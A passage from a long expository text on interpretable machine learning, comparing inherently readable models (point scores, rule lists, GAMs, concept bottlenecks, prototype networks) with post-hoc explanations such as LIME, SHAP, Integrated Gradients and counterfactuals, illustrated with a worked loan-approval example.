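However, the explanation is exact only about the model. Late payments add 2 points because past borrowers who paid late defaulted more often, but something the bank never recorded, such as illness, could have caused both the late payments and the defaults. In that case, if a relative covered the applicant's missed instalments, her score would improve but she would be no more likely to repay the loan. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, likewise distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding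 how the world works.

### How the main families work

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, describes a model as interpretable if its developers have constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the subject. The constraint differs between families of models.

Point scores are the oldest. Rudin traces them to a 1928 model for predicting parole violations, which gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", and notes that doctors have since written hundreds of them by hand. Newer algorithms learn the points from data. One of them, RiskSLIM, searches for whole numbers b between −10 and 10 that minimise

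(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of features with non-zero points)

where n is the number of past cases, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the person defaulted and −1 if not. The first part is small when defaulters get high totals and other people get low ones. A defaulter with a total of 3 contributes 0.05 to the sum, and one with a total of −1 contributes 1.31. The second part charges λ for every feature in use, so a feature that barely improves the predictions ends up with no points. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression would be easier, but according to Rudin it tends to give inaccurate models.

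RiskSLIM produced a five-item score that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Being under 25 adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and the other items concern prior arrests. Totals run from −1 to 4. The published risks follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), which gives 26.9% for a score of 0, 50% for 1 and 73.1% for 2.

Decision trees and rule lists use conditions instead of points. In a rule list, the first rule that fits a case decides it. Rudin gives a common objective for both:

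(share of past cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On 1,000 past loans, a list of three rules that makes 100 mistakes scores 0.100 + 0.03 = 0.130, while a list of five rules that makes 85 mistakes scores 0.085 + 0.05 = 0.135. The algorithm keeps the shorter list because its score is lower. Older methods add whichever single condition helps most at each step, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

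CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, finds the rule list with the lowest possible loss. Using records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find three rules for predicting an arrest within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The model predicts no arrest for everybody else. Its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool in US courts that uses more than 130 factors.

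A point score treats debts at 41% and 90% of income alike if "high debt" starts at 40%. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the points with curves. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write it as

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_k(x_k)

Each g is a curve for one feature. The fitting procedure builds it by combining simple standard curves and penalises roughness. For example, the curve for debt could rise steeply until debt reaches 50% of income and then level off. A loan officer can plot every curve, read off each feature's contribution for an applicant, and add up the contributions. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that additive scorecards, common in credit risk, have the same form.

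In an additive model, features cannot affect one another's contributions, so the model cannot reproduce f = x₁x₂, the multiplying model from the previous section. If it correctly outputs 0 for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must output 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for (1, 1), where the right answer is 1. Developers therefore often add terms for selected pairs of features, and they can draw each term as a contour map. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this kind.

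For photographs, the raw features are pixels, and giving points to single pixels would be meaningless. A concept bottleneck model instead uses a neural network to score the picture on concepts that people have named, and a simple formula then computes the output from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be "narrow joint space" and "bone spurs", and the output might be a grade of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and rerun the formula. However, only the formula is readable, because the network that scores the concepts is still a black box.

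Prototype networks compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. In the version Rudin describes, training selects typical patches, called prototypes, for each class, such as the head or feathers of a blue jay, and fits a measure of similarity between patches. For a new photograph, the network finds the patches most similar to each prototype, adds up the weighted similarities for each species, and outputs the species with the highest total. A user sees the matching patches side by side, and the network computes its totals from their similarities.

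### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin's central argument is that an explanation that matched a black box on every input would compute the same function and could replace it. A simpler explanation that cannot replace the black box must therefore be wrong for some inputs. For example, a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. Rudin concludes that people who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct cannot know whether to trust either the explanation or the model.

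Rudin also gives a real case in which a surrogate may have misrepresented how a model produced its outputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

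Some of her objections are more practical. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and a judge could see this immediately if the formula were public. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If errors are independent and each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of containing one, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

The paper's central argument is sound, but it proves less than the title suggests. It shows that a simpler surrogate model fails on some inputs, but the surrogate may still be right about a given applicant. The bank can run the surrogate and the black box on that person's application and check whether their outputs agree. It needs other tests to check whether the reasons for those outputs also agree.

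Many explanations are also not meant to reproduce the model. "With a typical postcode, you would have got the loan" is true of the bank's original black box if a rerun confirms it, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Rudin's argument does not apply to such partial statements. She objects to them because they are often insufficient, since the smallest change that reverses a decision differs from person to person and the applicant still cannot weigh facts missing from the database. Arrieta and colleagues accept that explanations must approximate, but ask that they be simple enough for their audience and still represent the model's essential features. This is a reasonable aim, but somebody has to decide which features are essential, and a bank that would rather not mention postcodes has an interest in leaving them out.

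Rudin acknowledges another objection, that interpretable models can take much more computation and expert time to build and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that methods which explicitly optimise for small models take significantly longer to train. Rudin answers that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is convincing for a table of loan records, where training takes minutes.

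The case for models that are interpretable by design is less convincing for images and text. A concept bottleneck usually needs people to label the concepts in its training pictures, so 20 concepts and 10,000 pictures require 200,000 judgements. Rudin concedes that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability and that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, but she reports that they have been about as accurate as the networks they were based on. With text, an additive model that gives negative scores to "not" and "bad" will score "not bad" as doubly negative, and large language models have to handle dependencies between words that are much further apart.

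Secrecy is a separate obstacle that better algorithms cannot remove. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation indicates that people could interpret it if the company published it. A vendor who sells individual predictions has little reason to publish a formula that customers could use for free. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The effect of either rule would depend on how often interpretable models perform as well as black boxes.

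### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

When DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, it included a graph showing accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. Rudin objects that the graph was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She calls the need for this trade-off a myth, especially for tables whose columns have a natural meaning. She gives the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, which led the team to correct problems in the data and drop false assumptions.

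Another test was a 2018 credit-scoring competition in which FICO required entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and that an additive model won the competition's Recognition Prize. She helped develop that model, so she is not a neutral source, but the competition was not designed to favour her approach.

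To explain why accurate and readable models might often exist, Rudin uses the idea of a Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

If the bank's best model is right 90% of the time and ε is one percentage point, every model with at least 89% accuracy belongs to the set. Finite data cannot identify a single best model among them. With 1,000 test loans, the standard error of a 90% accuracy estimate is about one percentage point, about the same as ε. Rudin argues that when the set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models. She presents this as a theory, and it gives no guarantee for any particular dataset.

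Two readable models may predict default with nearly equal accuracy but refuse the same applicant for different reasons, one because of her debts and the other because of her late payments. This lets the bank choose a model that does not use postcodes. But each model's explanation is exact only for that model, and the model's accuracy is weak evidence that its reasons are the real causes of default.

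Comparisons on tabular data partly support both sides. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, with 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off". Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared GAMs with neural networks on 430 datasets. The original researchers preferred the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the GAM on 19%, reported a tie on 9%, and were unclear about the rest. Doohan and colleagues analysed the reported error measures and found neither type consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, though this advantage shrank over the years.

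Most of those neural networks were tiny, however. Among the 35% of datasets for which papers gave enough detail, the median network had 21 parameters, not counting the input layer. The median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven features. Although the review is good evidence of what researchers in ecology or engineering usually try, it is weak evidence about the best black box they could have used.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *TabArena*. They chose 51 datasets out of 1,053 and tuned each model thoroughly, often with help from its developers. They rank models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on about 91% of datasets. The last column below gives the average percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the listed model's. All rows are for tuned models before any blending of different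 settings.

| Model | Readable? | Elo | Average gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1475 | 7.8% |
| TabM (neural network) | No | 1455 | 7.7% |
| EBM (additive, with pairs) | Largely | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Random forest | No | 1150 | 15.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes | 882 | 31.4% |

By the Elo formula, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets, which is evidence against the claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. But the gap is moderate. For yes-or-no predictions, the error here is the share of pairs that a model ranks in the wrong order, such as rating a borrower who repaid as riskier than one who defaulted. If an EBM ranks 80% of such pairs correctly, a model with a 15% lower error ranks 83% correctly. The EBM also rates higher than the random forest, which is not interpretable, and its lead over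 linear models is larger than CatBoost's lead over the EBM. A bank that compares a neural network only with logistic regression will therefore overestimate how much accuracy it must give up for an interpretable model.

The choice among interpretable models matters less for some tasks. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and did not include black-box models. When the output was a quantity, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best, and linear models ranked near the bottom. For yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a borrower defaults on a loan, the EBM had only a slight lead, and scores overlapped heavily for all but one weak method. Dataset characteristics did not reliably predict which model would perform best.

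Interpretable models used to compete best on small datasets, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks there. But Erickson and colleagues also tested tabular foundation models, which are networks that are pretrained on many tables and can then predict outcomes in a new one without further training. One of these, TabPFNv2, beat the other models by a wide margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a blog post from 2026, reports that such models have since been overtaking boosted trees on larger tables as well. Comparisons that were fair in 2024 may therefore already understate how far interpretable models trail the most accurate ones.

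All of this concerns tabular data. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), more complex models can be expected to do better when the relationship is itself complex and the data are plentiful and cover the relevant values well. Photographs and text often meet these conditions, but a loan table with a few dozen columns often does not.

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to choose between more accurate and more transparent systems from the point of view of an organisation that would use one. Participants favoured accuracy more strongly in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Their choices did not change when they had to justify them, or when performance was described as an error rate instead of an accuracy rate, although that wording did affect how much they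 trusted the same system. Because the experiment imposed the trade-off, its results concern what people prefer when they cannot have both accuracy and transparency. A bank choosing between an EBM and a random forest may not have to give up one for the other.

### Where a readable design is not enough

Even a tree much smaller than the earlier one with 20 questions can be hard to take in as a whole. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six questions in a row because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A tree within this limit can still have 64 end points, while Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two.

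Additive models have a similar problem, which counting their terms does not reveal. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the two-feature maps in models such as the EBM are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against expert knowledge. A map on which risk rises, dips and rises again as debt increases may be exactly faithful to the model and still make no sense to a loan officer. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted maps. This suggests that much of the irregularity is unnecessary, though six datasets are few. The irregularity also means that the EBM's place in the TabArena ranking depends partly on maps that people may be unable to read.

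A model's type does not determine whether people will understand it. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of real policy problems that found interpretable models were not inherently more explainable than black boxes. Only experiments with users can establish whether a given group understands a given model.

In concept bottleneck models, the difficulty is with fidelity itself. Suppose the bank trains a network to read account statements and score two concepts, "irregular income" and "rising debts", from 0 to 1. The final formula adds the scores and refuses anyone at 1.5 or more. Two applicants have the same finances but live in different districts:

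| | Irregular income | Rising debts | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant in district A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | Loan |
| Applicant in district B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Refusal |

The district made the difference, but a loan officer would read every score above 0.5 as "yes" and conclude that the bank refused the second applicant because of her income and debts. This problem, called concept leakage, can happen when developers train both steps together to predict defaults, because training then reinforces the use of any information that improves the final output, including information hidden in the exact size of a concept score. The final formula still describes exactly how the scores produced the decision, but the name "irregular income" no longer accurately describes what one of the scores measures.

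The bank could round every concept to 0 or 1 before the final step. Both applicants would then total 2, and the bank would treat them alike. But rounding discards legitimate differences between mild and severe cases, which can reduce accuracy. It also does not fully prevent leakage, since the network could still score borderline cases above or below 0.5 depending on the district. To detect leakage, an analyst would have to vary the district while keeping the finances fixed and check whether the concept scores change.

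Prototype networks have a comparable weakness in their measure of similarity. The network computes similarity from internal numbers that training has produced, and nothing ensures that two patches with similar numbers look alike to a person, or look alike for the reason a person would assume. If the network matches a bird's head to that of a clay-coloured sparrow, a birdwatcher will probably assume the match is based on the stripes on the crown, but it could equally come from similar lighting or blur in the two photographs. Rudin, whose example this is, writes cautiously in the caption that the top prototype "seems to be comparing" the heads.

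The location of a match is still useful when it is wrong, because it can show that the network relies on irrelevant information. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in the image because of the type of X-ray machine. A prototype consisting of that word would have exposed the fault at once. When the location is plausible, as with the bird's head, the heat map shows where the relevant information is but not how the network uses it, which is the same limitation Rudin criticises in saliency maps for black boxes. An analyst could brighten or blur the photograph and measure how the similarity changes, but that would be a post-hoc explanation of one component of an intrinsically interpretable model.

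## Explanations fitted to a finished model

Researchers have proposed far more ways to explain a finished black-box model than people commonly discuss. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) counts over 100 explanation algorithms in 30 surveys published since 2022, but only about 9% of them appear in ten or more of the surveys. Those few include LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017.

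A black box small enough to check by hand makes it easier to see how the main methods work. It uses two features. The first, a, is 1 if the applicant's income is high and 0 if it is low. The second, b, is 1 if she has made no late payment in the past year and 0 if she has. The model approves a loan only if both are 1:

f(a, b) = ab

A bank approves a loan for an applicant with a high income and a clean record, encoded as (1, 1), but refuses one with a high income and a late payment, encoded as (1, 0). An analyst who sees only the outputs has to explain both decisions.

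### LIME

LIME fits a weighted sum to the black box's outputs around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the assumption that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still be nearly linear close to a single case. The analyst first describes the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a letter or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. LIME makes copies of the input with random parts switched off, runs the black box on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

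Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is a copy, D is the distance between them, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω rules out any g that uses more than a chosen number of parts. The explanation is the list of weights in g.

Only four kinds of applicant are possible in the example, so the analyst can use all of them. If they count equally, the best weighted sum is

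g(a, b) = −1/4 + a/2 + b/2

| Applicant | Black box | Surrogate g |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, late payment (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 |
| High income, late payment (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Low income, clean record (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| High income, clean record (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |

The surrogate's output is off by 0.25 in all four cases. Yet if the analyst treats any output above 0.5 as an approval, the surrogate matches all four of the model's decisions, so its fidelity by the agreement formula is 100%. A user who reads the weights as reasons will think that a high income adds 0.5 to any applicant's score. But the refused applicant's high income made no difference, because the model would also refuse her with a low income.

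The −0.25 is also not a valid probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two repairs. The analyst can fit g to the model's logits, the unbounded scores it converts into probabilities, or constrain g's output to between 0 and 1. Both make the weights harder to interpret, because the weights no longer measure how much the probability changes.

The weights depend heavily on σ, the width of the neighbourhood. The table gives the results for the four applicants when D² is the number of features that differ:

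| Width σ | Weights for the approved applicant (income, record) | Weights for the refused applicant (income, record) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.98 |

With a narrow neighbourhood, each weight is close to the effect of changing that feature alone. The approved applicant would lose the loan if she lost either her income or her clean record, so both weights approach 1. With a wide neighbourhood, both applicants get the same explanation, because g then describes the model as a whole. All of these results are valid, but a user who does not know the width cannot tell whether a weight of 0.5 describes this applicant or all applicants.

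LIME's explanation also depends on how the analyst codes the features. The original procedure only switches off features that are present. The refused applicant, coded as (1, 0), has only her income to switch off, and the output is 0 with or without it. LIME never tests a copy in which she paid on time, so both weights come out as 0, and a user would wrongly conclude that the late payment had no effect.

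LIME also switches parts off independently, which ignores correlations between them. With more realistic loan features, it could produce a copy with three late payments and no debts. The black box's output for this impossible customer will still affect the weights.

Most real inputs have too many parts for LIME to try every combination, so it uses a random sample. Twenty parts allow over a million copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in one of their timing tests. A second run draws different copies and can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because distant copies count for little, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that users should not overlook it. Opinion has since moved towards that warning, and in 2026 Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME their lowest rating for stability, based on their judgement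 of the literature rather than measurement. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers revised every one.

LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words with the largest weights included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. The exact weights hardly matter for a finding this crude, but they matter much more to a loan applicant who wants to know which of two features led to her rejection.

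Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits that more copies cannot remove. First, the parts that the analyst switches off may be unable to express the model's reason. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, for example, switching off patches cannot show this. Second, the model may be far from linear even close to the input, as the AND rule is.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the features and the winnings are the change in output from some reference case. The features arrive one at a time in a random order, each gets credit for the change it causes on arrival, and its score is the average over all orders. For the approved applicant, starting from (0, 0), there are two orders:

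| Order of arrival | Credit to income | Credit to payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0 | f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 |
| Payment record first | f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 | f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The general formula groups orders by which features have already arrived:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features that excludes feature i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

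SHAP applies this rule to predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, among methods with the additive form described earlier, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy requires the scores to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to have a score of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score does not fall. The equally weighted surrogate above fails local accuracy because it returns 0.75 for the approved applicant instead of 1.

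Lundberg and Lee also found weights for the altered copies that turn LIME's regression into a way of computing Shapley values. This version, called KernelSHAP, puts infinite weight on the copy with every feature and the copy with none, which forces the surrogate to be exact on both. In the example, the result is

g(a, b) = a/2 + b/2

The surrogate now gives the correct 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), but it is wrong by 1/2 on the other two applicants. A user who wonders how a late payment would have changed the approved applicant's result might subtract the record's score of 1/2 and expect an output of 1/2, but the model outputs 0. Shapley scores divide up one output and do not predict the effect of changing a feature.

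They also don't show how the features combine. If the model computed (a + b)/2 instead, the approved applicant's scores would still be 1/2 and 1/2, even though each feature would then contribute independently of the other. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension, the Shapley–Taylor index, that also scores groups of features. For the AND rule, it gives 0 to each feature alone and 1 to the pair, which describes the rule exactly. But with 20 features, there are 190 pairs to report.

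Computing the scores exactly requires the model's output for every combination of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above 20 features. KernelSHAP therefore samples combinations and returns estimates. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values faster, in time roughly proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of end points in each and D their depth. This makes SHAP fast to compute for the boosted trees that banks might use on loan tables, but computing the values exactly does not establish what they mean.

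### What counts as a missing feature

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to substitute a value. The simplest method is to use a fixed baseline, a single reference case that supplies the missing values. The refused applicant's explanation then depends on which reference case the analyst chooses.

With the baseline (0, 0), both of her scores are 0. She differs from this baseline only in income, and the model refuses both of them, so there is no change in output to divide between the features. With the baseline (1, 1), the output falls from 1 to 0. Her income is the same as the baseline's and gets 0, while the late payment gets −1. Both explanations are correct, but the first compares her with someone who has a low income and a late payment, and the second with someone who got the loan. A user who saw only the two zeros would wrongly infer that neither feature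 contributed to the refusal. People who ask why the bank refused them usually want to know how they differ from those it accepted, so the second baseline is the better choice here.

The analyst can also use a whole population as the reference, but then has to decide how to treat correlated features. Suppose that the bank has 100 past applicants:

| | No late payment | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
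| High income | 30 | 20 |
| Low income | 10 | 40 |

Suppose too that everyone with a clean record lives in district A, that everyone with a late payment lives in district B, and that the model ignores postcodes. One option is to fill in missing features from random past applicants, whatever the known features are. Sarpong and Commey call this the interventional choice. The other, the conditional choice, is to draw only from past applicants who share the features already known. The refused applicant, who lives in district B, then has four sets of exact Shapley values:

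| What replaces a missing feature | Income | Payment record | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values: low income, late payment, district B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed values: high income, clean record, district A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Values from random past applicants | +0.05 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Values from past applicants who share the known features | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The last two rows each add up to −0.30, because 30% of past applicants got a loan and she did not. In the last row, the postcode accounts for half of that total, although the model never uses it. This is because the conditional choice credits a feature for the information it provides, and knowing that she lives in district B is enough to infer a late payment. A reader who overlooked this would accuse the bank of discriminating by district.

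Filling in from random applicants avoids this error, but it runs the model on people who cannot exist in this population, such as someone in district B with a clean record. The AND model gives sensible outputs for them, but a large network may return almost anything for cases unlike its training data, and a user would mistake those outputs for the model's ordinary behaviour. Random filling is still the better choice for auditing whether the bank's model uses postcodes, because it always gives 0 to a feature that the model ignores.

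In the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional choice, then assume that features are independent to simplify the calculation, which turns the conditional choice into the interventional one. They offer a further shortcut, exact only if the model is linear, that replaces missing features with their averages. In the example population, these averages are 0.5 for high income and 0.4 for a clean record, so the model returns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, although its average output is 0.3.

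This problem is better known now than in 2017, but a user can still miss it. According to Sarpong and Commey, TreeSHAP supports both a conditional and an interventional version, and the two give different scores whenever features are correlated. KernelSHAP fills in missing features from a fixed reference by default. Sovrano and colleagues give exact SHAP values their top mark for including only features that influence the output. The postcode in the last row is a counterexample, since the values in that row are also exact. The mark is justified only for some ways of filling in missing features.

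### Integrated Gradients

An analyst with access to a neural network's internals can use its gradients, but a gradient taken only at the applicant's own values can miss an important feature. Imagine a score that rises with income up to €30,000 and then stays level. At €42,000 the gradient is 0, although the applicant would score far lower with no income. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to correct this. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

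IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) ] dα

The line from zero to €42,000 crosses the range where income still affects the model's output, so income gets credit. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

In the AND model, the gradient for income is b and the gradient for the payment record is a. For the approved applicant and the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2, as in the multiplying model used earlier to compare taxonomies. For the refused applicant and the same baseline, income gets 0 because its gradient, b, stays at 0 along the whole line, and the record gets 0 because it does not change. With the baseline (1, 1), only the record changes, from 1 to 0, while its gradient stays at 1, so its score is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1. Shapley's rule gave the same values for the same baselines.

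Software replaces the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. With 20 steps, their formula gives each of the approved applicant's features 0.525 instead of 0.5, so the total is 1.05 instead of 1. This check cannot detect a poor baseline, because the scores add up correctly for any baseline.

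A baseline can be harder to choose for photographs than for loans. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image because it contains no objects. But the formula multiplies each gradient by the difference from the baseline, so a pixel that is already black always gets 0. If a classifier recognises a blackbird by its colour, the darkest feathers will get no credit, and a user may conclude that the classifier ignores them. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing the numbers that represent the words with zeros, although this does not correspond to any real sentence.

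The straight line also passes through inputs that may not exist, such as an applicant with half a late payment. A second black box that computes a²b makes the same decision as ab for all four possible applicants, since 1² is 1 and 0² is 0. Yet for the approved applicant, with (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to income and 1/3 to the record. Shapley's rule gives 1/2 to each because it uses only the four real cases. A user who compared the two black boxes by Integrated Gradients would wrongly infer that the second bank gives more weight to income than the first does. The objection is weaker for pixels, which can take intermediate values, though a photograph at 30% brightness may still be unlike anything in the training data.

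Sundararajan and colleagues give another case where the methods differ. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts, the one an applicant's income supports and the one her collateral supports. Her income supports one unit and her collateral three, so she receives one. If both amounts start from zero, Integrated Gradients gives income all the credit for the loan, because income is the smaller amount throughout. Shapley's rule gives half to each, because neither would secure a loan alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

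Sundararajan and colleagues nonetheless argued for Integrated Gradients from first principles. They required that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get equal scores, which DeepLIFT and LRP fail to ensure. This requirement does not apply to the networks ab and a²b, because their outputs differ for fractional inputs. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements. Sarpong and Commey (2026) accept that such results support Integrated Gradients as the standard member of its family, but add that each proof fixes the kind of method and the path in advance. They list newer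 variants that adapt the path to the model or pass through blurred versions of the picture instead of darkened ones, all of which still require a choice of starting point.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the decision, without assigning scores. For the refused applicant, the change is to remove the late payment, which turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). An applicant at (0, 0) would have to change both features. The approved applicant has two counterfactuals, since either a low income or a late payment would have led to a refusal, and a user who saw only one would learn only one of the rule's two conditions.

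The method took its current form in a paper on the GDPR. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without requiring the company to disclose how its model works. A program searches for the input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the real input. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend

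d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the data. Dividing by it makes a change of €1,000 in income count for less than a change of 1,000 in the number of late payments. This distance also favours changing only a few features, which makes the result easier to read.

Different distance measures can produce very different advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score (LSAT) and their race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48. With an unscaled squared distance, the search returned a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible, and an LSAT score of 45.9. Grade averages vary over a much smaller range than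 exam scores, so a change that was large for a grade average added little to the distance. With the recommended distance, the search left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the LSAT score to 32.4.

That experiment also produced good evidence that race affected the predictions. For both Black students in the published examples, the counterfactual changed their race to white as well as changing their LSAT score. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to reach a different output. For example, a bank could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got a loan if her debts were lower, even if a different postcode would also have got her the loan.

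Rerunning the model can confirm that a counterfactual is true of the model, but not that the change is possible. The refused applicant cannot undo a late payment. She can wait until it is more than a year old, but by then her income or the bank's model may have changed. Wachter and colleagues admit that their search treats features as independent. If the model used more features, the search could return a counterfactual with a higher income and the same time in her current job, although she would have to change jobs to earn more. If she did, she might be refused again because of her short time in the new job.

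They defend independence as a sensible assumption when an applicant is checking her file for errors. If the late payment belongs to somebody else with the same name, correcting it will not affect her income, and she can learn from the counterfactual that the correction will get her the loan. This defence is sound for contesting a decision but much weaker for advice about the future. Wachter and colleagues did not yet consider the method reliable for photographs, because the smallest change that alters a classifier's output tends to create an image slightly unlike any real one.

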